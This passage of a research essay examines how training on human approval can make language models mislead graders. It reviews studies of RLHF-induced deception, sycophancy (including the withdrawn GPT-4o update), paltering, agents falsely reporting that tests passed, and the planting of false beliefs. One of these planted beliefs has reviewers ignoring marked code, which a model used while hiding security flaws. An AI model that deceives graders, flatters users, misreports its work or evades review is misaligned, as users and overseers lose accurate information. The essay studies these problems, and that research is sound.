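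A useful critique therefore gives the judge something to check, such as an input that makes a program fail. If the judge takes the critic's word, the critic's errors replace the judge's own. Training can make this worse, because a critic rewarded for convincing the judge has an incentive to predict the judge's verdict. It might ignore a real mistake that the judge would not accept as one, or invent a plausible mistake. Elasky and colleagues cite research in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes reported problems that did not exist.

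### Breaking a question into parts

A grader who can't judge a whole answer may be able to judge its parts. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) briefly describes iterated amplification, in which developers create a training signal for a hard question by combining answers to easier ones. To assess a claim that a new factory would be profitable, for example, separate graders could check the expected sales, the cost of materials and the calculation that combines them.

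Splitting the question into parts removes an error if the grader judges every part reliably and the parts together settle the question. A false conclusion must then rest on a false part or a faulty combination of parts, which someone will notice. But if the model chooses the parts, it could leave out the one that matters, such as a lawsuit that might close the factory. The conclusion could then be false even though every answer is true.

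Small error rates also help a dishonest model more when it can predict the errors. Suppose an argument has 50 steps, one of which is false, and graders accept 1% of false steps. If they miss false steps at random, they accept this one about 1% of the time. If they always miss the same kind of false step, a model that has learned this can use that kind and have it accepted every time. If graders also reject 1% of true steps at random, a 50-step argument with no false steps passes only about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰), so an honest model loses reward on long arguments.

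The flaw in a long argument may also be too hard for anyone to find. Elasky and colleagues call this the problem of obfuscated arguments, which are persuasive but hard for a judge to evaluate. They cite a theoretical form of debate designed to reduce the risk, and a separate study that compared oversight methods in four games. In that study, debate did best for a given skill gap between the overseer and the system it oversaw, but every method worked less often as that system grew stronger.

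## What training on human approval has been seen to do

To support the argument that training can reward dishonesty, an experiment has to show that graders approved of a model's answers more often after training even though the answers were no more accurate, and that the model believed something other than what it said. The first result alone would mean that the answers mislead graders, but not that the model is dishonest, because it may be just as mistaken as they are or have no belief on the matter. The experiments so far provide much better evidence about approval than about belief.

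### Graders with a few minutes to decide

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on rewards that stood in for human judgment, then asked people to grade answers the models gave before and after the training.

In the reading task, each question came with a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and two possible answers. A model based on Meta's Llama 2 chose one and wrote an argument for it. The 35 graders, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, a model based on DeepSeek-Coder wrote short programs, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each one. They could run the program and write their own tests. A program counted as correct only if it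 passed all the benchmark's tests for it, 34 on average.

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model with two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments about similar questions and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' replies. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the graders fairly well, since they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

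| | Reading, reward from similar questions | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Graders' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. With the first reward model, graders were less accurate than chance after training. They were not trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it (558 seconds, compared with 540).

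Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The programs became harder to read, so graders relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One program passed all four of a grader's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's.

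Wen and colleagues also trained models with an accurate reward, given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Accuracy then improved, approval rose slightly or fell, and graders' acceptance of wrong answers increased much less. This suggests that the misleading answers came from the flaws in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. Under the flawed rewards, approval and overestimation rose together, a pattern Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation.

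The study did not measure what the models believed. It came closest by testing a probe that had almost perfectly detected faulty programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. On the models trained for approval, the probe did little better than chance. The models may have known about the faults in a way the probe could not detect, or they may not have known about them.

### The missing passages

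Other researchers later examined the study's code and found that the reading model had received only about the first 480 tokens of each passage during training. They used GPT-4o to check whether these shortened passages contained enough information to answer the questions, and in 88.6% of the training examples they did not. The reward models did not receive the passage at all.

On most questions, the reading model could only guess, and the reward model could only judge how convincing the argument sounded. Before training, the reading model chose answer B 88.5% of the time. When the critics repeated the training, their models gave the same letter almost every time.

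This weakens the case that the model was dishonest more than the case that training misled graders. A model that has not seen the relevant part of a story probably has no belief about which answer is correct, so it can't be hiding one. It might still be misreporting when it presents an invented quotation as real, if it internally represents the quotation as invented, but nobody tested this.

The critics then repeated the Chatbot Arena version of the reading experiment. With the original code, the reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. Next they gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. This required a newer model, Llama 3.1, which can process longer texts. They also asked it to reason before choosing an answer, and changed the reward model's instructions. With these changes, accuracy rose along with the reward, to more than 70%.

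When the critics kept the new model and instructions but again removed most of the passage, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the passage therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy. The new model or the new instructions also made a difference, but the critics did not test them separately.

The replication covered only one of the three experiments and involved no human graders, so it can't show how often people would have accepted the new model's wrong answers. In the programming experiment, the critics found that about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short. A limit on the length of the programs might also have encouraged dense, unreadable code. The critics doubted that these faults explained most of the programming result, and they accepted the general claim that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead.

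The original team replied that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. A reward model that doesn't see a long passage imitates people who are too hurried to check it. The team had not told the models to deceive anyone, trained them on examples of deception or deliberately rewarded deception. They said common training software often shortens texts, although large AI companies may have enough computing power to avoid this. They accepted that people could disagree about where to draw the line between intended and unintended deception.

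The reply reasonably defends hiding the passage from the reward model, but it is less convincing about hiding it from the model in training. A model can read the whole passage even when a grader lacks the time. The experiment also leaves out the case that matters most for honesty, in which the model has the evidence and the grader does not. The programming result is stronger, because most of the problem descriptions were complete and the reward resembled what graders did in practice. It remains good evidence that training on a weak check can produce errors that people miss.

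### What a shop assistant claims and believes

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure both claims and beliefs. They use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of statements made without regard for their truth.

Their main experiment takes place in a simulated shop. A customer who can see only the prices asks an AI assistant for a product with a certain feature, such as 8K resolution. The researchers varied whether the assistant's information about the cheapest product showed that it had the feature, showed that it did not, or left the question open. They ran 1,200 scenarios of each kind, using two Llama models before and after training for user satisfaction. Another language model classified the assistant's claims. The table shows how often the assistant claimed that the product had the feature.

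| The assistant's information | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

The share of Llama 3's claims that matched its information fell from about 71% to 44%, averaged over the three kinds of scenario. Meanwhile, satisfaction rose, and more than 80% of responses received the top rating after training.

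To estimate the model's beliefs, Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it gave to each statement being true. They then calculated a "Bullshit Index":

index = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it claims are true, and μ₀ is its average belief in those it claims are false. σ is the standard deviation of its beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claims are true. The result, r, is the correlation between belief and claim.

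Suppose a model is 90% sure that each of five products has a feature and 10% sure that each of another five does. If it says that only the first five have the feature, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it says that three of the others have it too, μ₁ is 0.6, μ₀ is 0.1, σ is 0.4 and q is 0.8, so r and the index are both 0.5. If the model always claimed the opposite of what it believed, r would be −1 and the index would again be 0. The index therefore measures indifference to belief, and researchers need the sign of r to distinguish an honest model from one that consistently lies.

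After training, the index was 0.285 higher (95% confidence interval: 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had become less committed to reporting the facts, but not much more confused about them.

The strongest evidence of misreporting comes from the scenarios where the product lacked the feature, because the assistant's own instructions contradicted its claim. In the "unknown" scenarios, the assistant made things up but might have had no belief about the feature to contradict.

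The study infers a model's beliefs from its output, so the doubts raised earlier about relying on output apply here too. If training also taught the model to answer the multiple-choice questions optimistically, its beliefs would seem to match its claims, and the index would understate the problem. The index could also rise without any new dishonesty if training only made the model worse at multiple-choice questions, because the belief estimates would be noisier. The models were also small by current standards, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Even so, this study comes closer than Wen and colleagues' to showing that training for approval can make what a model says differ from what it believes.

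On the project's website, Liang and colleagues suggest that the ratings rewarded false claims because people gave feedback while implicitly predicting how things would turn out. For example, a customer who has just been falsely told that the cheapest television has everything they want is likely to be satisfied, though that may change when the television arrives.

### Misleading without a false statement

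The trained assistant also used more *paltering*, which means misleading people with true statements. For example, an AI financial adviser might mention a fund's strong past returns but leave out its high risks. In the shop, Liang and colleagues found that paltering increased by 57.8% after training. They also estimated how much each kind of misleading language reduced the value customers got from their purchases. The loss associated with paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, making it more harmful than unsupported claims after training.

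An assistant that palters, meaning it misleads with true statements, can be truthful and honest in the sense used here, since it may believe everything it says. Rewarding models for asserting only what they believe would not remove this behaviour. Training would also have to reward candour, which is difficult because a grader can't easily notice what an answer leaves out.

The paltering figures are less reliable than the counts of false claims, because people find this kind of language hard to classify. Human raters agreed with each other only slightly more than they would by chance. The AI judge that produced the figures matched the majority of human raters in 70 to 90% of cases. The increases were much smaller outside the shop. Paltering rose by about 7.9% across 2,400 scenarios with many kinds of AI assistant.

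### The GPT-4o update

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model people used through ChatGPT, because it was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

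The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can click after a response. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. Training on user approval may therefore have contributed to the sycophancy, but it is unclear how much.

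In tests before release, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

In its first statement, quoted in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI described the responses as "overly supportive but disingenuous". "Disingenuous" suggests that the model said things it did not believe, but OpenAI presented no measurement of the model's beliefs. Even with such a measurement, some of the behaviour would be hard to classify as honest or dishonest. For example, encouraging an angry user to send a rude message is harmful, but it is not an assertion that the model could believe or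 disbelieve.

### Tracing sycophancy to the reward

The GPT-4o update changed several things at once, but Shapira and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the reward. They tested whether the preference for agreement they had found in reward models predicted what happens when developers select for high reward.

Researchers divided prompts containing a user's mistake into those where the reward model gave higher average scores to responses that agreed with the mistake and those where it gave higher average scores to corrections. For each prompt, a language model wrote several responses, and the researchers kept the one with the highest reward. As they increased the number of responses to choose from, the one they kept agreed with the mistake more often in the first group and less often in the second. Selecting for reward can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on which responses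 the reward model scores higher. A model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

Shapira and colleagues also derived a formula for how much idealised training changes the probability of agreeing with a mistake:

change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the probability of agreeing before training, and β again measures how strongly training favors high-reward responses. The average of e^(β × reward) is m₁ for agreeing responses, m₀ for corrections and Z for all responses. p(1 − p) is close to zero when p is, so training usually has little effect on falsehoods that the starting model almost never tells.

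The exponential also gives extra weight to the highest rewards, so strong training can have the opposite effect from weak training. Suppose a model agrees with a mistake half the time and every correction earns a reward of 1. Nine in ten agreeing responses earn 0, but one in ten is so charming that it earns 5. Corrections earn more on average (1, compared with 0.5), so a developer who checked only average rewards would expect training to reduce sycophancy. With weak training (β = 0.1), the probability of agreement does fall slightly, to 49%. With stronger training (β = 1), it rises to 85%, because the few charming responses get most of the weight.

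Annotators may prefer agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that if annotators share the misconception, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. ChatGPT users do this when they click the thumbs-up button, so the conjecture would help explain why OpenAI's new reward favoured agreement.

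This is the clearest evidence that a preference in the reward can cause sycophancy. It concerns publicly available reward models, not OpenAI's, and the researchers measured the preference using agreeing and correcting responses that they had told a model to write. They also measured agreement with false statements, not belief. When a model agrees with a user's mistake, its own estimate of the facts might still be correct, or the user's confidence might have changed that estimate.

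### Models that oversell their work

AI systems increasingly carry out long tasks, such as writing and testing software, and then report on what they did. A user who reads only the report may approve of a false claim that the work is finished. In July 2026, two researchers argued that current models often oversell their work and claim to have finished before they have, but are not dishonest in the way people are. When challenged, the models tend to act embarrassed and later do the same thing again, whereas a person caught exaggerating would typically become defensive or tell more lies.

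The researchers think that behaviour that looks dishonest is different from a general disposition to deceive. In their experiments, training models on false answers had little effect on the models' honesty in unrelated tasks. They suggest that a deceptive disposition might require more, such as a stable role, private information that the model keeps over time, and repeated success at concealing it.

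This argument is about how far dishonesty spreads, and it doesn't make the individual claims honest. A model that has seen two tests fail and reports that all of them passed is misreporting, even if it admits the failures as soon as someone asks. A quick admission also isn't good evidence that the model knew its report was false, because models also admit to errors they did not make, as in Wang and colleagues' password experiment.

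Reports about completed work are easier for researchers to assess because the system's actions leave a record. If the record shows that the model received the results of the failed tests, the model had the relevant information, like the shop assistant whose instructions said the product lacked the feature. If the model never ran the tests, its claim resembles those the assistant invented about unknown features.

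We can't tell from the record whether a reward for approval caused the false report, because a prompt alone can have a similar effect. When Liang and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to serve an institution's interests as well as the user's, its unsupported claims increased by 26.1% without further training. To find the cause, developers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, rewarding one based on its report and the other based on the record of what it did. They could then compare how often each makes false claims.

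## Does training on accepted falsehoods change what a model believes?

When a grader's verdicts train a model to give a false answer, the model might come to believe what it now says, or it might keep its old belief and learn to say something else. The answer is untruthful either way, but the model is misreporting its belief only if it has kept the old one.

Whether training changes a model's beliefs or only its answers affects what people can do about the problem. If the model still represents the truth, a different kind of question or a probe might reveal it. If the belief has changed, the false answer is honest, and the model may no longer contain the truth. Belief change would also weaken premise 4 of the argument about graders, because the model would disagree with the graders less often.

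### Two outcomes behind the same answer

Suppose graders have rewarded a model for claiming that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The table shows the expected results of four kinds of test under each outcome.

| Test | The model now believes the claim | The model has only learned to say it |
|---|---|---|
| Free answer to "Is the Great Wall visible from the Moon?" | "Yes" | "Yes" |
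| Probabilities of "yes" and "no" as multiple-choice options | Favour "yes" | Favour "no", unless training also changed how the model answers multiple-choice questions |
| Probe trained on unrelated statements | Groups the claim with true statements | Groups the claim with false statements |
| Reasoning that depends on the claim, such as whether a motorway of the same width would be visible | Follows from the falsehood | Follows from the truth, unless the question also triggers the trained answer |

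Researchers can't tell the two outcomes apart from the free answer, so they need the other tests, each of which has weaknesses. A model might also rely on the claim in some contexts and reject it in others, and then neither column describes it well.

### Wrong answers in four subjects

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers that contradicted what the models already knew. The questions were arithmetic word problems, trivia, and questions about cooking and the rules of sports. The researchers told a model to answer each question incorrectly, then had it rewrite the answer three times, making it more wrong each time. Another model scored every answer for wrongness from 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels. When asked where to see the Eiffel Tower, a model answered Madrid at the lowest level, London at the middle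 level, and at the highest said that the tower was floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

They then fine-tuned separate copies of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B on each level, and others on correct answers for comparison. The training data contained only the questions and answers, without the instruction to be wrong.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues wanted to know whether this would cause *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow subject makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. Earlier studies had produced it with openly harmful data, such as bad medical advice. A wrong answer about a cake recipe or a football rule is harmless by comparison. They asked the models two sets of questions unrelated to the training data and used AI judges to count the misaligned or concerning responses.

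In mathematics, 4% of answers to one of the two sets of test questions were misaligned after training on the mildest errors, and more than 60% were after training on the worst. Misalignment also rose with the severity of the errors in the other three subjects. The less the original model had believed the answers in a training set, the more misaligned it became, with a correlation above 0.8 in every subject on one set of test questions and above 0.7 on the other. The models kept most of their general knowledge, so the training had not simply damaged them.

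To see what the models believed, the researchers gave them multiple-choice questions on problems from outside the training data. Each question had six options, the true answer and one wrong answer from each level. The researchers rotated the letters so that a preference for "A" would not affect the results. When the fine-tuned models answered freely, their answers were about as wrong as the ones they had trained on, but their multiple-choice probabilities still favoured the truth. According to the table, this is the pattern to expect from a model that has only learned to say the falsehood.

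As the training answers became more wrong, however, the probe became less able to tell answers of that kind from true ones, which would suggest that the models were coming to represent them as true. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call the disagreement between the free answers, multiple-choice probabilities and probe results "internal inconsistency", and suggest that it causes the misalignment.

The experiment cannot establish that cause, because the answers a model disbelieves most are also the most absurd. Training on confident nonsense might make a model careless or perverse in general, whether or not it believes the answers. The correlations also rest on only about five points per subject, if each level of wrongness counts as one point. Five unrelated points would show a correlation of 0.8 or stronger, positive or negative, about one time in ten. Chance is unlikely to explain the same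 pattern in four subjects, but the exact strength of the relationship is uncertain.

### One false fact, taught in two ways

In a second experiment, the researchers taught the same falsehoods in different ways. They started with 20 facts and kept the 12 that the original model clearly believed, including the result of Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. For each fact, they wrote 120 questions that assumed neither the fact nor the falsehood. Some were directly about the fact, and others had answers that depended on it, such as whether a British phone plan with EU roaming would work on a trip from London to Paris.

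The researchers then had a model write false answers under two kinds of instruction. In the *instructed-false* version, they told it to answer incorrectly on this one subject, as if Britain had voted to remain, and never to admit that the claim was false. In the *immersive-false* version, they described a world in which the false outcome had happened, along with its consequences, and told the model that it knew this to be true. They deleted both sets of instructions before fine-tuning, so any difference between the trained models had to come from the wording and content of the answers.

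To measure what was left of the original belief, the researchers applied a probe to true and false statements about each fact and calculated:

surviving belief = (average score of the true statements − average score of the false ones) / spread of scores on unrelated prompts

The spread is a standard deviation, which makes the results comparable between facts. Suppose the true statements average 2.0, the false ones average 0.5, and the spread is 1. Surviving belief is then 1.5, and the model still represents the truth as better supported. If the averages after training were 0.6 and 1.1 instead, surviving belief would be −0.5, and the model would represent the falsehood as better supported.

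All the models trained on instructed-false answers asserted the false fact, but they differed in how much of their original belief survived. Models that kept more of it were more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on the other. Surviving belief therefore accounted for about 92% and 59% of the variation in misalignment (the squares of the correlations). Pluto was an exception, with more misalignment than its surviving belief predicted.

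The immersive-false answers caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. For the twelfth, about mitochondria, the two versions tied on one set of test questions and the immersive version did better on the other. The gap was large for Pluto and the world's largest ocean, but close to zero for several other facts. Most of the immersive models scored below zero on surviving belief, so on this measure they had come to believe the story.

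Since both versions assert the same falsehood, the claim's absurdity can't explain the difference between them. This is better evidence than the first experiment that belief matters, but it still doesn't isolate belief, because the two sets of answers differ as texts. A simple word-counting classifier told them apart 89.3% of the time, but only 59.6% of the time on a fact it had not trained on. Misalignment also rose more slowly with surviving belief in the immersive models, so two models with the same surviving belief could differ in misalignment, which means something else about the answers must have contributed.

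The two experiments are also less consistent with each other than the researchers suggest. In the single-fact experiment, models were more misaligned when the probe still separated truth from falsehood, but in the experiment with five levels of wrongness, they were more misaligned when it separated them less. The theory that misalignment comes from saying what one disbelieves fits both results only if the multiple-choice probabilities measure belief better in the first experiment and the probe measures it better in the second.

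If the theory is right, rewarding a model for falsehoods it disbelieves could do harm well beyond those falsehoods. This partly conflicts with the finding described earlier that training on false answers had little effect on honesty in unrelated tasks. The studies measured different things, and the effect may depend on how obviously false the answers are. Developers could not rely on filters to catch the problem in advance, because an AI judge flagged about 1% or less of each false-fact dataset as harmful, compared with 95.5% of a dataset of bad medical advice.

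### Planting beliefs with documents

Other researchers have tried to change beliefs on purpose. For example, they want to know whether they could replace a model's knowledge of how to make a poison with harmless misinformation. This would work only if the model relied on the falsehood, since a model that merely repeated it might still give the real recipe to a persistent user.

In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) started with a detailed description of a world in which a false claim was true. They had a language model use it to write tens of thousands of documents like those found online, such as articles and textbook passages, then fine-tuned another model on them. In one set of documents, it was common knowledge that cakes bake at 450°F, rather than the usual 350°F.

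The researchers tested the trained models with multiple-choice questions, open questions, and a harder test in which the model read both the true and false versions of a claim and reasoned about which was true. Models took up a wide range of false claims, but on the harder test they were less likely to favour the false version when it was less plausible. After training on documents about an inverse cube law of gravity, Claude 3.5 Haiku used the false law to solve a physics problem, but recognised the correct inverse square law when it saw the two together.

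A model can act on a claim that it rejects on reflection. In another test, Wang and colleagues planted the claim that human reviewers always ignore code marked with a certain kind of comment. They then told the model to hide security flaws in a user's program. The model sometimes added the comment, although it almost always identified the claim as false when comparing it with the truth. So a model's use of a falsehood in a task is weaker evidence that it believes the falsehood than it seems.

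In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of planting 24 false facts in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B: stating them in a prompt, editing the parts of the model thought to store a fact, and training on synthetic documents. They judged how deeply the model believed a false fact by whether it used the fact in related tasks, maintained it when challenged, and represented it internally the way it represents things it knows.

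For the cake claim, the related tasks included programming a smart oven and estimating a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot its ovens run. Models that had read the claim in a prompt used it about as readily as models trained on documents, while directly edited models mostly did not use it.

However, the prompted models abandoned the false claims when challenged. Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, and had another AI system argue against them over four turns. Models trained on documents generally kept their false beliefs, and some tried to persuade their opponent. Giving a reasoning model more time to think also made almost no difference. In one case, it noted that 350°F was the common advice but still chose 450°F.

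Plausibility again limited what training could make the model believe. The model believed most firmly in claims about events after its training data ended, which nothing it had learned contradicted. It often rejected claims that conflicted with basic knowledge, such as the cubic law of gravity, when it examined them.

Models applied the false facts to related tasks better when they were trained on many kinds of document than when they were trained on paraphrases of a single description. It also seems to matter that the documents are consistent with the false claim. Wang and colleagues first reported that revising the documents greatly strengthened belief, but then found that a programming error had left some of the unrevised documents inconsistent with the claim. After they fixed the error, revision helped only modestly.

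A model can also learn a falsehood without learning what follows from it. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used probes to measure how training on synthetic documents affected two smaller Llama models. The model with 8 billion parameters learned false claims about cakes largely in isolation. The probability assigned to those claims rose from 0.09 to 0.47, but the average for related claims, which should have become more likely, fell by 0.02. In the model with 3 billion parameters, the average for related claims rose by 0.27.

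In the same study, training on false facts made true and false statements in general harder to tell apart. In the larger model, the gap between their average probabilities fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on ordinary conversations left the gap unchanged, but training on correct mathematics also reduced it, to 0.75, so some of the change may come from training on an unusual kind of text.

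### False facts in the prompt

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that would believe whatever false fact a prompt supplied. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, each preceded by the relevant fact inside a special tag. Then they put a new falsehood in the tag and asked questions. They counted the model as believing the falsehood only if it acted on it without citing the tag or prompt in its answer or reasoning.

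On simple questions, the original model met this standard 9% of the time. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. When the original model went along with a tagged fact, it nearly always said where the fact came from. The trained model invented supporting details and dismissed the true version as out of date. But it gave up its claims more readily when challenged than models trained on documents about a single fact, and the most outrageous falsehoods were still hard to instil.

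Claims about events after the end of the model's training data took hold firmly in Slocum and colleagues' experiment but poorly here. The model had no knowledge of these events, so it tended to attribute the claims to the prompt. A lack of contrary knowledge helps a claim take hold only if the training also supplies something that looks like the model's own knowledge.

Sutradhar and Roger also used a *Jacobian lens*, which converts a model's internal activations into the words they make more likely in its output. They counted how often words such as "false", "wrong" and "incorrect" appeared as the model processed an answer. These words were common when the original model processed a false claim from the tag. In the trained model, they were no more common for false claims than for true ones. This suggests that the trained model was not internally marking the claims as false, although a model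 could in principle represent disbelief in a way those words do not capture.

In a final stage, Sutradhar and Roger used reinforcement learning, with an AI judge that read the model's reasoning and answer and rewarded the model for treating the false fact as true without mentioning the fact's source. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to training with a grader who endorses falsehoods. On several tests, this training brought the model level with models trained on documents about one fact, and it made the model defend the false fact for longer when a user pushed back. The model did slightly worse on questions that assumed the truth.

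The improvement is hard to interpret because the judge rewarded the same behaviour that the researchers used to measure belief. As Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge, the model may have learned to stop mentioning the prompt without believing the fact any more than before. A grader who rewards confident agreement with a misconception creates the same problem, because the reward discourages the hesitations and caveats that might have revealed disbelief.

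### When measures of belief disagree

The tests conflict in more than one of these studies.

| Model and training | Free answers and tasks | When comparing versions or under challenge | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, trained on the most wrong answers | False | Multiple-choice probabilities favour the truth | False answers look more like true ones |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, trained on documents about cubic gravity | Uses the false law | Recognises the true law | Suggests belief for planted facts overall |
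| Llama 3.3 70B, with a false fact in its prompt | Uses the false fact | Often abandons it | Mostly groups it with true statements |
| Llama models, trained on documents about plausible false events | Use the false fact | Keep it | Often cannot separate it from true statements |

Only the last row gives a consistent picture of belief. The results for prompted facts are one reason to be cautious about probes, because the model dropped a claim when challenged even though the probe had grouped it with true statements. The smaller Llama study gives another. Before any training, the probe assigned a probability of 0.85 to the false claim that astronomers had discovered a new dwarf planet in 2024. It may have been measuring how plausible the claim sounded.

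Multiple-choice probabilities have a different weakness. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained their models on written answers, not on choosing letters, so the models may still pick the right letter because training didn't affect that choice. Seeing the options also makes the question easier, since a model could prefer Paris to an option that has the Eiffel Tower floating in the sea without firmly believing that the tower is in Paris.

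Slocum and colleagues built a stricter probe to test whether a model's activations reveal which facts are planted falsehoods. They planted 20 true and 20 false facts in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and added 20 unplanted facts. To test each of the 60 facts, they trained a probe on the other 59. These probes identified most of the planted falsehoods, including some that ordinary probes had classified as true. They missed all the false events dated after the model's training data ended and three of the five dated before.

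A model may still believe a planted fact even if a probe can detect that the fact was planted. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and one stricter probe responded partly to how normal a statement seemed. That probe may have picked up traces of how the model learned the fact.

A model that is only pretending to believe a claim can pass behavioural tests of belief. When another researcher told a model to pretend to believe a false claim about honey, it scored 100% on all four of Wang and colleagues' behavioural tests. A model that has learned from rewards to keep up a pretence might do the same without being told to. Models trained to detect lies may not help much either. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognise other models' lies. On unfamiliar kinds of lie,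 these detectors barely outperformed models that had only been prompted to look for lies.

### What this implies for graders' mistakes

Apart from Sutradhar and Roger's final stage, these experiments trained models on supplied texts rather than with a grader's rewards. Since rewards reinforce only answers the model already gives, the worst cases in *Knowingly Wrong*, such as an Eiffel Tower floating in the sea, are unlikely to arise from ordinary grading. Popular misconceptions are more likely to arise this way, because a model may repeat them often enough to be rewarded.

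Training is most likely to change a model's beliefs when the false claim is plausible, the model has little knowledge that contradicts it, and the training text consistently works out the claim's consequences in many settings. A grader's mistake about an obscure historical date could meet the first two conditions. The model might come to believe the wrong date and report it honestly.

Misreporting is more likely when the model knows the truth well and the training rewards a bare assertion. The Great Wall example fits, since much of what people write about the claim calls it a myth. Graders also score a chatbot's replies one at a time, and this rarely gives the model a coherent account of a world in which those replies would be true. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found that training on political views stated in conversations had less effect on questions further from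 the original topic, although it still affected results on a test for gender bias.

The same point came up in a dispute about synthetic documents. One critic compared the trained models to Communist Party members in the Soviet Union, who could repeat what they read in *Pravda* when the occasion required it without necessarily believing it. One of the researchers replied that the training used web-style documents instead of teaching a chatbot to recite lines, and that the models could not pick out the planted facts even when told about the method. This is a fair defence of training on documents, but it doesn't resolve the concern about graders, because they do reward a chatbot for what it says.

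Models trained to give officially approved answers would be a more realistic test. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues say censored models are an important case they did not examine, and point out that teaching a model to deflect a question differs from teaching it to contradict its own knowledge. A useful study would test the two separately, because training a model to state an approved falsehood may replace its belief rather than leave it unstated, as a refusal does.

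The role of plausibility is the best supported of these conclusions, because several studies found it using different models and tests. The document experiments and the 12 single facts both support the benefit of a coherent story, but nobody has shown that belief itself explains the lower misalignment. Researchers could test this by using documents to make one copy of a model believe a false claim, then training that copy and an untouched one on the same short answers asserting it. To learn about graders, they could instead reward both copies for asserting the claim, then check what each believes using questions unlike any the grader had seen.

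## Scoring rules that make an honest report the best report

A grader who only accepts or rejects answers gives a model no reason to say how sure it is. Developers can also ask the model for the probability that its answer is right, and score that probability once they know whether it was. A *proper scoring rule* gives the model the best expected score when it states its real probability.

### What a reward for right answers pays for

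Suppose a model scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If it is 30% sure of an answer, it scores 0.3 on average by giving that answer and 0 by saying "I don't know", so it should guess to maximize its score. It can also sound certain without lowering its score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that accuracy is not a proper scoring rule because it counts only the final decision. A model that gives a spam email a 51% chance of being spam gets the same score as one that gives it a 99% chance.

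A penalty for wrong answers discourages some guesses. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a quiz that other researchers proposed, with a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If t is 0.75, the penalty is 3, and a model with exactly 75% confidence has an expected score of 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 if it answers. It should therefore answer only when its confidence is above 75%, but its choice shows only whether its confidence is above or below that threshold.

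### The Brier score

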